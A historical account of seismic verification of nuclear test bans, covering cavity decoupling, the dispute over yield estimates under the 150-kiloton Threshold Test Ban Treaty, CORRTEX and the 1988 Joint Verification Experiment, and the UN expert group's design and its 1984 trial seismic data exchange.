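A government could try to hide a test by decoupling, the idea that had so damaged the talks in 1959. This means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal at the source. An ordinary test takes place in a hole that is tiny compared with the cavity the explosion creates. The pressure pushes the surrounding rock past its elastic limit, so the rock flows outwards and stays there. At low frequencies, the strength of the seismic waves is roughly proportional to the volume of new cavity. If the original hole is large enough, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock only flexes and springs back. The explosion is then fully decoupled, and a larger cavity would not weaken the low-frequency signal any further.

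In 1960, an American series of chemical explosions in cavities, called Cowboy, supported the theory, but the cavities reduced the seismic signal by less than the factor of 300 that Albert Latter had calculated. The United States later tested the theory with nuclear explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 it set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device packed tightly in the salt, and the explosion left a stable cavity. Two years later it set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity. Sterling's low-frequency signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity.

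Decoupling reduces the signal much less at high frequencies, probably by a factor of seven to ten, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A packed explosion deforms a large mass of rock and so sends out strong low-frequency waves, which a cavity suppresses more than high-frequency ones. This was one reason for the interest in high-frequency stations close to possible test sites. A decoupled explosion that a network detects may also be easier to identify, because it breaks no rock and releases no natural stress that could make its signal look like an earthquake's. Sterling was a single small explosion in salt, so estimates for larger explosions or other kinds of rock rely on extrapolation.

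The required cavity grows quickly with yield. For a sphere in hard rock about 1 km down, Richards gives a minimum radius of

R = 25 m × Y^(1/3)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Hiding 1 kiloton takes a radius of 25 metres and a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. Hiding 10 kilotons takes a radius of 54 metres and ten times the volume. During the US Senate's debate on the comprehensive treaty in 1999, the majority leader said that a 70-kiloton test could be made to look like one of 1 kiloton. Richards replied that this would require a cavity some 200 metres across, which nobody could build even in the open. The gas inside it would reach about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it would be radioactive.

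One way to make a cavity is with another nuclear explosion. Salmon was 14 times as powerful as Sterling, so at the same ratio a tester would need a 14-kiloton explosion to make a cavity that could hide a 1-kiloton test, and other countries would notice the 14-kiloton explosion. Earlier Soviet tests had left suitable cavities, but their positions were mostly known. The alternative is to dissolve salt with water and pump out the brine. For a 5-kiloton test this might take up to a year, and the tester would have to bring in enormous quantities of water and dispose of the brine. The work was hard even without any need for secrecy. In 1962 the Vela programme planned a cavity for a 0.1-kiloton test, which was to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 the programme had spent more than $3.2 million and had not started on the cavity.

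Seismologists largely ruled out another way of hiding a test, waiting for an earthquake and firing soon afterwards. The Soviet Union set off an explosion of about half a kiloton in Kazakhstan about a minute after a large earthquake in the east of the country. The earthquake hid the explosion on an ordinary Norwegian recording, but the explosion stood out clearly after seismologists filtered out the low frequencies. A mining blast is a better disguise, because the tester can choose when it happens. The hardest case for a monitoring network was a decoupled test of a few kilotons under cover of a large mining blast.

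In 1988 virtually all the experts the Office of Technology Assessment consulted agreed that nobody could hide a test above 10 kilotons. Most thought that stations inside the Soviet Union and strict rules on chemical explosions would lower this threshold to about 5 kilotons, although estimates ranged from 1 to 10. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, a tester could muffle the explosion in a cavity in granite as well as salt, and there was no convincing evidence that a network could identify it.

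Another paper from Livermore, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, called a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", since no technology can rule out every very small test. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a ban could be adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed that risk. Richards emphasises how many things a cheating government would have to get right. It would have to find a suitable site, dispose of the excavated material secretly, prevent any leak of radioactive gas, and control the yield of each test in a series. He believes only a country with long testing experience could manage all this, and that it would spend billions of dollars to learn little. His argument is more persuasive for a series of tests than for a single small one, which would give a government fewer chances to make a mistake.

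### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons from the end of March 1976. The choice of limit had little to do with verification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on 150, and the Americans raised the figure before the Soviets could reply. Stations all over the world could detect explosions of that size and recognise them as nuclear tests. To check the limit, however, seismologists had to convert a magnitude into kilotons, and the formula that worked for tests in Nevada gave the wrong yield for tests in Kazakhstan.

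Richards and Zavales quote formulas for the two main test sites that seismologists published in 1981 and 1992:

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

East Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

According to the National Research Council, the largest Soviet tests under the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.1. The Kazakhstan formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, or a yield of about 160 kilotons. The Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons. With the Nevada formula, a Soviet test close to the legal limit would therefore appear to be more than three times the limit.

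The difference comes from the rock deep under the two sites. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. American seismologists had known about such differences since the mid-1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to Longshot, an 80-kiloton American test in the Aleutians in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons.

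As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring service began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the service's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting for the difference between the Nevada and Kazakhstan test sites. But it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The government's formula was secret, but the published formulas for the two sites give an idea of the effect. For a 150-kiloton test they differ by 0.4 units of magnitude. If only half of that is subtracted from the magnitude of a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan, the Nevada formula gives an estimate of about 265 kilotons. From 1981 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

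The estimates also had random errors. Officials said they were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Pentagon official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine object that a 300-kiloton test had only a one-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and an equal chance of being measured at 600 or more. If the errors are independent, the chance that five such tests would all look legal is about one in 100 million, so random error would do little to hide repeated cheating. An error in the site correction is more serious because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, and here it made the Soviet tests look too large.

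The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, of which about ten had a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, their estimates for about the same number were above the limit. Some high readings are inevitable if a country tests right up to the limit, because about half of its largest tests will be measured as slightly too big. Several statistical studies, including an early one at Livermore, found the Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

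Seismologists could also reduce the random error in their yield estimates by combining independent estimates from P waves, surface waves and waves guided along the crust. If each was good to a factor of two, the combined estimate would be good to a factor of about 1.5. Combining them would not correct an error common to all three; that required measuring explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

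### Measuring inside both countries

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and did not resume until February 1987. To calibrate the site, the researchers instead used chemical explosions of known size, which the Soviet side set off nearby. One station 255 km away clearly recorded an explosion of only 10 tons, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

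This was encouraging for detecting small tests, because explosions of 10 to 20 tons produced strong signals at the high frequencies where decoupling works least well. But data from a few stations in one region were not enough to judge how well a network would perform across the whole Soviet Union. The project had a more immediate political effect, since it showed that the Soviet government would now accept American seismic stations on its territory. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Academy and planned about 20 stations.

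The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. However, at 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between device and cable would change the result by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could be about as accurate once calibrated for the Soviet test site.

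CORRTEX also needs advance notice and a prepared hole, so it cannot detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials chose it partly to keep attention away from a comprehensive ban. Both had a stake in the argument, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. But they can cite Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban. He wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw the method's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it would delay further restrictions on testing.

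The American and Soviet governments tried out yield measurement close to the explosion in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, the Americans in August and the Soviets in September, while specialists from the other side attended. The measurements gave both sides a figure for checking the seismic estimates. At the Nevada explosion, the Americans had CORRTEX cables in the hole with the device and in a separate hole nearby.

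According to press reports, the cables gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, and pointed out that the method the United States preferred had indicated an American violation. American officials replied that the test was clearly below the limit. The cable readings are consistent with that, because an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 around 140 kilotons gives a range of about 108 to 182. But the Soviet Union could have made the same defence of many of the tests that the United States had called likely violations.

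The US government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion, or of five earlier tests for which Moscow had supplied figures, so outside scientists could not use this data. A Soviet journal helped somewhat in 1989 by publishing the yields of many older tests. A Norwegian array had recorded the waves guided along the crust from four of these, and all four yield estimates agreed with the published figures to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small, but it supported the claim that seismology could measure yields as accurately as CORRTEX.

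In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. New protocols provided for measurements at the test sites, the Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The statistical case for Soviet compliance had been available before the joint experiment. The experiment added practical experience with a method that the American government was willing to accept. The administration still told the Senate that it would need a further period of implementation, of unspecified length, before it considered any tighter limit on testing.

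## How the Group was set up in 1976, and the system it designed

Calibrating test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan could settle a dispute between two governments, but for a ban open to every country, governments also had to agree on which stations would report, what they would measure and where they would send the results. Before 1976 the Conference on Disarmament had discussed such questions only at occasional meetings of experts. Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, attended one of these meetings in July 1973 and concluded that they would never lead to anything concrete. According to Console, who was also there, the two wanted experts to work together continuously under the Conference, with a clear mandate from governments and a consistent agenda.

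### From a Swedish working paper to a decision

On 26 March 1976 Sweden submitted two working papers. One outlined a network of about 50 highly sensitive stations around the world that would regularly send data to an international centre. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976) summarises the debate that followed. Sweden believed that a monitoring system could detect, locate and identify most events equivalent to about 1 kiloton, and that no technical obstacles to verifying a ban seemed to remain. Britain estimated from its own studies that the limit for existing networks was between 3 and 50 kilotons, assuming the tester did not try to hide the explosion.

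In April, 16 experts from eight countries discussed verification in Geneva at Sweden's request, and on 22 April Sweden formally proposed a standing group. Britain supported the proposal but rejected Sweden's optimism, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976). The British delegate described an "area of darkness" below a body-wave magnitude of about 4.5, where seismologists could not tell explosions from earthquakes. He thought that a 50-kiloton test could fall within this area in some circumstances, but that international cooperation could improve the identification of larger events.

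The United States also supported the proposal, provided that the experts kept to technical matters and left governments to judge whether a monitoring system was good enough. Sweden's draft already contained that restriction.

Canada gave "belated and unenthusiastic support", according to *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Basham, 1976), an internal paper by a government seismologist who became Canada's expert in the Group. Basham pointed out that more advanced countries could already gather and analyse large amounts of seismic data themselves, and asked whether an international centre would allow the others to make their own assessments. But because of Canada's size and its position between the two main nuclear powers, other countries would use its recordings whatever it decided. By taking part, it could at least influence how they interpreted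 the data.

### The mandate and the working rules

The Conference set up the Group on 22 July 1976. It asked the experts to specify a network of existing and planned stations, the data these should supply, how to send the data, the work of the data centres, and the cost. It also asked them to estimate how well such a system would detect and identify events. But the Group's responsibility was to be "purely scientific", and it was not to "assess the adequacy of such a system for verifying a comprehensive test ban".

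The Group could therefore calculate the magnitude at which a network would probably detect an explosion in a given region, but could not say whether that was low enough for a treaty. This restriction kept the argument between Sweden and Britain out of the Group. It also made joining easy for a government that opposed a ban, because the decision stated that nominating an expert did not commit a country to accepting the system.

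Unlike Sweden's April draft, the final mandate allowed the Group to base its estimates on "experimental exercises" with all or part of the network, as well as on existing data. The Group's technical tests later relied on this idea.

Any member of the Conference could nominate experts, as could other members of the United Nations if the Conference invited them. The Group chose its own chair. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden was chair until his death in November 1982, and the Group unanimously elected Dahlman the following February. Frode Ringdal, the scientific secretary, worked at NORSAR in Norway.

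Under its rules, the Group had to seek consensus, but any expert who disagreed could add a separate view. In practice, all three of its design reports were consensus documents. The experts agreed on the whole main text of the 1984 report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) and on the appendices containing recommendations and instructions. They put national research in other appendices and made clear that these reflected the views of individual countries.

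The Group's first mandate lasted until March 1978 and its second until July 1979. In August 1979 the Conference adopted a third, which set no end date, and the Group worked under it for more than four years.

### Who took part

Most of the countries at the first session, in August 1976, were Western or neutral. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country to attend, and Britain and the Netherlands publicly urged others to join. The table combines the attendance record for that session with Console's list for the first mandate and the Group's own list for the third. Each country appears in the column where it is first listed.

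| | August 1976 | By March 1978 | By March 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries and allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, United States, West Germany | New Zealand | |
| Eastern bloc | Romania | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland, Soviet Union | |
| Neutral and non-aligned | Egypt, Finland, India, Nigeria, Sweden | Pakistan, Peru | Algeria, Austria, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico |
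| China | | | Observer |

The Soviet Union had sent an expert by the second session. Basham's confidential account for the Canadian government, *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977), describes him as fairly active but without draft material to contribute. He promised a list of Soviet stations, and the Group's first report, finished a year later, used five of them in its calculations.

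An editorial in *Nature*, reproduced in NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1978), called this a promising sign, but noted that the informal channels seismologists used to exchange data still closed on days when the Soviet Union tested. It said regular data from the five stations were unlikely before governments signed a treaty, because Moscow would regard possible evidence of its own tests as a state secret.

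France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, did not take part at first and so had no role in the early design. China was participating as an observer by March 1984, and a Chinese expert appears in the Group's official photograph of July 1986. France was still missing from the 1984 list of participants.

In 1980 the Group set up five study groups, each with two leaders. According to a United Nations progress report from that July, three of the study groups had one leader from the East and one from the West. A Canadian and an East German led the work on stations, a Czechoslovak and a West German the work on routine measurements, and a Norwegian and a Bulgarian the work on exchanging waveforms.

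### The design of 1978

The Group submitted its first full report in March 1978, after five sessions. It proposed a network of more than 50 existing or planned observatories with better instruments and stricter reporting. The observatories would send their data over the Global Telecommunication System, the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) network for exchanging weather observations. International data centres would combine the data, locate events and send the results to every participating country.

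The weather network was a practical choice because it was the only fast link in many remote places. The ARPANET, an American computer network and forerunner of the internet, already carried seismic data to Norway and Britain, but extending it worldwide would have been extremely expensive.

Estimates of the network's performance came mostly from calculations. The calculated coverage was much worse in the southern hemisphere, where there were few good stations. For explosions in hard rock in most parts of the northern hemisphere, the *Nature* editorial put the detection threshold at 1 or 2 kilotons and the identification threshold at perhaps 5 to 10 kilotons.

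Political interests affected even this technical work. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977) describes a Soviet request for an extra calculation that would assume every station was as good as a modern research observatory. The Soviet expert said he wanted to show what a network could achieve under the most favourable conditions. Basham, a Canadian, suspected him of wanting a flattering result, because the Soviet government maintained that countries could verify a ban with their own instruments and an exchange of data. Basham therefore made sure that the report stated the limits of such calculations.

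The experts argued longer over the number of data centres. Several said that one would be enough scientifically. The Dutch expert concluded that a demand for more was political and outside the Group's remit. The Soviet Union insisted on a centre on its own territory, and therefore on more than one. It cited the weather network, whose main hubs were in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. The experts eventually agreed on a sentence proposing more than one centre "in order to achieve a reliability acceptable to all". Judging by Basham's account, the Soviet demand almost certainly decided the matter, although a spare centre does make a system more reliable.

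The Group avoided another dispute by cutting back its treatment of how to estimate yields, which American experts had opposed from the start. It moved the subject to an appendix, and by August 1977 Dahlman, who was in charge of the appendix, had removed its figures, its tables and the section on differences between the American and Soviet test sites. Washington's estimates of Soviet yields were too high because they did not fully correct for those differences. A consensus report that covered them, written by both sides' experts, might have helped to correct the error, but it would have been much harder to agree on.

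### Each state draws its own conclusions

Under the Group's design, data centres would not decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Basham found that the American, British and Soviet experts wanted to leave this decision to national authorities. The Swedes accepted this in private but pressed for the centres to collect extensive data for identifying events. He had the impression that the Finnish and Norwegian experts wanted something closer to a "super data centre", which would analyse all the evidence itself.

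When Sweden presented the report, it explained that under the final arrangement the centres would locate events and compile the data needed to identify them, and each party to the treaty would make its own final assessment (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting*, 1978). The main purpose was to let countries with little expertise in detecting tests judge the evidence independently, which answered the question Basham had raised in 1976.

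The arrangement would work only if all parties trusted the centres. Sweden therefore argued that the major nuclear powers and their allies should not be the only ones to run them. It offered to pay for and operate one itself, with staff from other countries and free access to the facilities.

### Level I and Level II data

The Group divided the data into two levels. Level I data were short measurements that each station would routinely report for every signal it detected. Level II data were the recorded waveforms, which stations would supply only when a country requested them through a data centre.

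The most important Level I measurement was the arrival time of the first wave. According to the United Nations text of its 1979 instructions, the Group asked analysts to read this time to a tenth of a second. To take an invented example, a station might report that a P wave arrived at 04:12:37.4 with an amplitude of 12 nanometres and a period of 0.8 seconds. A data centre could use the time to help locate the event, and the amplitude and period to calculate its body-wave magnitude.

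The corresponding Level II data might be a recording of the ground's movement for several minutes around that arrival. Unlike the three numbers alone, the recording would let an analyst look for the faint reflection from the surface that reveals an event's depth, or check whether the station had measured the right wave.

The experts disagreed about how much to include in Level I. At the second session, Japan warned that too many measurements would overload the stations, while Sweden wanted to gather a lot of identification data early. In its 1978 report, the Group asked for eight measurements for a weak event and 52 for a strong one.

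The Group left waveforms out of the routine exchange for several reasons, including their size. A five-minute recording of motion in three directions, with 20 readings a second in each and 16 bits per reading, would contain 18,000 readings, or 288,000 bits. Console gives the speed of a telex line in the 1970s as about 80 bits a second, so sending one such recording would take an hour. A station detecting ten events a day would need the line for ten hours. If each of the eight measurements for a weak event takes five 8-bit characters, a Level I report is 320 bits long, and the station could send all ten reports in 40 seconds.

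The weather network could carry times and amplitudes but was unsuitable for digital waveforms. Many stations also still recorded on paper, so they had no digital waveforms to send. An early draft of the 1978 report estimated that measuring the times and amplitudes would require up to three full-time seismologists at each station, although Canada thought it could do much of the work centrally.

### The reports of 1979 and 1984

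The United Nations' *Second Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1979) added detailed instructions to the outline. Its appendices explained how to extract the Level I measurements and code them for transmission, and included a sample station bulletin and a WMO study of how to route the messages. The instructions had to be detailed because two analysts who measure different parts of the same wave can report different magnitudes for one event.

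For its third report, the Group reviewed more than 200 national contributions over nine sessions. It kept the basic design but found several weaknesses. Stations were slow to adopt common technical standards, and Africa and South America still had too few good stations. Extracting the Level I data by hand still took a lot of work, and automatic methods were promising but difficult. The Group also wanted better depth estimates.

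Experiments had shown that even very small arrays produced useful data, and that stations could observe surface waves much more often than seismologists had expected. After the Group's trial exchanges, the WMO had approved the regular exchange of Level I data over its network from 1 December 1983. Research in some countries had shown that modern telecommunications could quickly carry as many waveforms as a country might request. The Group nevertheless kept waveforms available only on request until after the Soviet Union proposed in 1986 that they be exchanged more freely.

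In 1977 the Group's members disagreed on when to hold a full trial of the system. Norway wanted results before the end of 1978, while the Soviet Union suggested waiting until a treaty was in force. Basham reports that the Soviet experts gave no clear answer when American and Japanese colleagues asked in private whether they would take part earlier. The Group's first report, in 1978, recommended a trial because calculations could not show how the network would perform in practice. Because of the disagreement, it left the details for later. The 1984 report included preliminary instructions for the trial and a preliminary operations manual for the data centres.

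### The trilateral talks and the Group's survival

In 1977 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a comprehensive ban among themselves, also in Geneva, so the experts had good reason to think that governments might soon need their design. Basham noticed that the Swedish experts stopped pressing controversial points once these talks were under way.

Ringdal reports that the three governments agreed on an international exchange of seismic data, an exchange of additional data from high-quality stations inside their territories, and arrangements for on-site inspections to find out whether an event had been a nuclear explosion. These were much greater concessions than the Group could have recommended, since its mandate did not cover inspections.

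The talks stopped in 1980 without a treaty. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had deteriorated badly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, did not resume the negotiations. The three governments had already settled a number of verification questions, so a lack of seismological knowledge was probably not the main reason the talks failed.

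The Group held seven more sessions between February 1981 and March 1984. It could continue because its mandate came from the Conference and did not depend on the three-power talks. It also asked little of governments. Countries paid for their own research and contributed their own stations, many of which they were modernising anyway to study local earthquakes. A government could take part without accepting a ban, or even agreeing that the system its experts were designing was adequate.

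Critics had objected to this lack of commitment from the beginning. In 1976 Nigeria regretted that the Conference had ignored its suggestions for tying the Group's work more closely to a test ban. It said that a lack of political will, not of scientific information, was preventing agreement. East Germany warned that technical discussions could create an illusion of progress. Mexico said that these discussions "only thickened the smokescreen of technical considerations" that hid some nuclear powers' unwillingness to stop testing.

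Sweden replied that the experts needed time, but that governments had no reason to wait for them and should start political negotiations at once. When it presented the 1978 report, Sweden repeated this demand, expressed deep concern that multilateral talks had still not begun, and called the report the only tangible result the Conference had achieved so far that spring.

All three critics still sent experts to the Group. Nigeria attended the first session, East Germany offered data on one of its stations at the second, and Mexico had joined by 1984. The critics were right that the Group put little pressure on the nuclear powers, which could praise its work and continue testing. There is less evidence that it delayed a ban. The three powers opened their talks the year after the Group first met, and by the time the talks ended, the Group had described how countries could exchange the seismic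 data.

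## The first technical test, 1984: exchanging measurements by telex

The Group's design relied on a communications network built for weather forecasters, so the Group tested the network first. Its third report, which the Conference on Disarmament issued in March 1984, describes two trial exchanges. Fourteen countries took part in the first, in October and November 1980, and kept their messages short to avoid straining the network. Many messages never arrived, and others arrived more than once because the network broadcast them and parts of it formed loops.

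Twenty-one countries joined the second trial, in November and December 1981. The organisers had left two of them off the list they gave to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), so relay centres did not forward most messages from those two. A few long-distance circuits delivered 95 per cent of messages, but the overall rate was lower. A significant number were lost at or between the main relay centres, and nobody could establish why. About one character in 2,000 arrived wrong. A report of a weak event took 40 characters, so roughly one such report in 50 would contain an error.

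In 1982 five countries tested the network with a much heavier load, two weeks of invented data for 68 stations. This time 97 per cent of the messages arrived, but only one country could quickly resend a missing message. The Group still had no significant experience of sending data from Africa, South America or Antarctica when the WMO's permission for regular use took effect on 1 December 1983.

### The plan for 1984

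In August 1984 the Group agreed on procedures for a much larger trial, GSETT-1. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) quotes its stated purposes. Countries would practise extracting Level I data, the short measurements read from seismic records, and sending them to experimental data centres. The centres would practise storing the data, recovering lost messages, and compiling and returning event bulletins. Carl Romney, who had given Congress discouraging earthquake estimates a generation earlier, helped run the American part of the exchange.

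The test covered signals recorded from 15 October to 14 December 1984. The Group set aside the days up to 26 October to get communications working, and the data centres kept issuing bulletins until 15 January 1985. Peter McGregor of Australia coordinated the test.

The fullest account of the results is the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the French text of the Group's fourth report. At first 27 countries signed up, and ten more joined after the Group appealed for wider participation. One of the ten was France, which had not been taking part in the Group's meetings. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries supplied data. The Soviet Union contributed only one station, at Obninsk, about 100 km from Moscow, although the Group had used five Soviet stations in its 1978 calculations.

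Experimental data centres operated in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The Group had also wanted one in Lima, but there was too little time to prepare it, and Peru's link to the weather network could not carry the traffic.

### One earthquake's path through the system

Romney and colleagues reproduce a message from a station in New York State that shows what an analyst reported. The station sent its recordings by satellite to a computer near Washington, which compared the strength of the last two seconds of ground motion with that of the preceding minute. On 10 December the computer detected a signal that had arrived at 03:39:50. An analyst could then display the waveform, reject the detection if it was a false alarm, and correct the computer's measurements.

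The analyst's report began "EP 033950.0", meaning that a P wave emerged gradually at 03:39:50.0. The report did not include the direction of first motion, which the experts of 1958 had relied on. The next lines gave the P wave's period, 0.8 seconds, and its amplitude, nearly eight times that of the background noise. An S wave followed at 03:46:15, and the surface waves reached their maximum at 03:56:55. In a two-letter comment, the analyst classed the source as distant.

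A program put the measurements into the agreed format, and the American national data centre sent the message to the weather network's office in Maryland for broadcast. Messages typically took between a few minutes and half an hour to reach the international data centres.

Elsewhere the first stage was much slower. *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts* (North and Basham, 1985) describes how the station operator at Mould Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, developed photographic records and measured them by hand. The operator sent the results by radio telex to Resolute, 500 km to the east. From there they went by satellite to a ground station near Montreal and on to Ottawa, where someone retyped them from a paper copy. Yellowknife's telephone lines were too poor for its array data, so the staff there sent computer tapes to Ottawa by express mail, which took one to four days.

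Each international data centre first used a computer to extract the numbers from the messages, then worked out which readings from different stations belonged to the same event. Stockholm and Washington used a program written by Swedish seismologists that grouped the readings automatically and calculated each event's location, depth and magnitude. In Moscow an analyst sorted a chronological list of P waves into groups by hand before a different program calculated the locations. At all three centres a seismologist reviewed the results. Each centre issued a preliminary list about a week after the events and a final bulletin about a week later, so that late data could be included.

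### Lost, late and duplicated messages

Participants exchanged nearly 4,000 messages over the weather network, including about 2,400 original reports of measurements, 700 retransmissions and 400 bulletins. On average, 74 per cent of the measurement reports reached the data centres at the first attempt, and 83 per cent after retransmission. The figure was 96 per cent for European countries and 40 per cent for Peru. Of the bulletins that the data centres sent back to participants, 87 per cent arrived.

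About a quarter of all the data reached no centre. Only 44 per cent of the data from southern stations reached at least one centre, compared with 89 per cent of the data from northern stations. This gap was serious because the southern hemisphere already had too few good stations.

Slow circuits to Africa and South America explain part of the loss, but the Group thought organisational problems were probably the largest cause. Countries that had given the WMO proper notice got 88 per cent of their messages through after retransmission, against 83 per cent for all countries. Relay centres forwarded only messages whose headings were in their routing tables, and the company that maintained Canada's tables had been on strike for six weeks until the day the test began. Canada had requested the headings it needed by mid-October, but the company did not add them until 13 December, one day before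 the recording period ended. Canada therefore missed the coordinator's messages, including those giving the headings of new participants.

Duplicate messages were also a problem. Canada received 1,845 different messages and 1,333 extra copies, and some Italian messages arrived as many as 25 times. The Group had designed its own procedure for recovering lost messages because the weather network had none. But the three data centres requested missing messages independently, so national centres often had to resend the same message to each of them. At Stockholm, 58 per cent of the messages recovered this way arrived too late for the bulletins.

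Only 4 or 5 per cent of messages had garbled text or other obvious transmission errors, but nearly half contained some irregularity that prevented fully automatic processing. Most of these irregularities must therefore have come from the people and programs preparing the messages, or from unclear instructions. Programmers in Washington had to keep rewriting the software that read the messages as new kinds of irregularity appeared.

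### The analysts' workload

Most stations still took their measurements from paper or film. The basic list had 13 measurements per event. Only 15 stations attempted the extended list, which could exceed 50 measurements for a large event. One analyst could generally do a station's work in an eight-hour day, and some countries reported needing only two hours. Canada, with three stations, needed two people working 50 to 60 hours a week, plus the equivalent of about one full-time person at Mould Bay and Yellowknife.

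Small local events added a lot of work. Some stations recorded hundreds of quarry blasts, and analysts could not always tell them from local earthquakes. During the test, New Zealand's Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus.

Computers helped less than their designers had hoped. At the American national data centre, a program measured the amplitude and period of each signal, but the analyst rejected most of its results, often because a later wave had arrived during the interval being measured. The American team dropped two of the automatic measurements after about two weeks.

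### How far the three centres agreed

Between 27 October and 14 December the centres located 953 different events, or about 19 a day, counting every event that appeared in at least one centre's final bulletin. The Conference on Disarmament report compares the bulletins for the whole period and for its last two weeks, when the centres exchanged provisional results and tried to reconcile them.

| Data centre | Events, 27 October–14 December | Share also located elsewhere | Events, 1–14 December | Share also located elsewhere |
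|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 415 | Stockholm 87%, Washington 87% | 154 | Stockholm 93%, Washington 92% |
| Stockholm | 761 | Moscow 47%, Washington 80% | 208 | Moscow 69%, Washington 87% |
| Washington | 757 | Moscow 48%, Stockholm 80% | 215 | Moscow 66%, Stockholm 84% |

Moscow located far fewer events than the other centres, but they confirmed most of the ones it did locate. The totals differed partly because the centres did not receive the same messages, and not all of them used data from countries that had joined late. They also applied different standards. Moscow's program gave reliable locations only with more than eight to ten stations, while Stockholm and Washington followed the Group's advice to maximise the chance of finding new events. Those two centres located about 40 per cent of their events using five stations or fewer.

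An event located from so few stations may not be real. A location requires at least four arrival times, and with only four there is no extra reading to check them against, unless an array also supplies a direction. Seismologists at Stockholm and Washington rejected nearly a fifth of the events on their computers' preliminary lists, although the Group had given them no common criteria. The Group wanted further study of how many of the remaining events located from few stations were real.

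Agreement improved markedly in the last two weeks. The table implies that Moscow had found only about 39 per cent of Stockholm's events in the preceding five weeks, compared with 69 per cent in December. Much of the change came from Moscow, which increased its daily total from about 7.5 events to 11, while the other two centres' totals hardly changed. Reconciliation exposed errors and missing events, so it probably improved the bulletins. But by then the centres were correcting their lists after seeing each other's results, so the higher figures do not measure how well three independent analyses agreed.

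### What the test could not measure

The Group declared the test a success, which was fair given its stated purposes. Countries on both sides of the Cold War had operated a common system for two months, and when Egypt's messages could not reach Washington directly, the Moscow centre forwarded one. The test also led to specific changes for the next one, such as at least six weeks of preparation instead of two, weekly reports on message traffic, direct links between data centres, and common criteria for accepting events.

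The delivery rates, however, were higher than a more evenly spread network would have achieved. Stations were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the best circuits carried about three-quarters of the measurement reports. If half the stations had been in the southern hemisphere, and each hemisphere's success rate had stayed the same, only about two-thirds of the data would have arrived.

For the same reason, the Group refused to draw conclusions about how small an event the system could detect. It had used the stations governments offered rather than choosing stations for the best coverage. The test therefore could not settle the 1976 disagreement between Sweden, which thought most 1-kiloton explosions were identifiable, and Britain, which did not.

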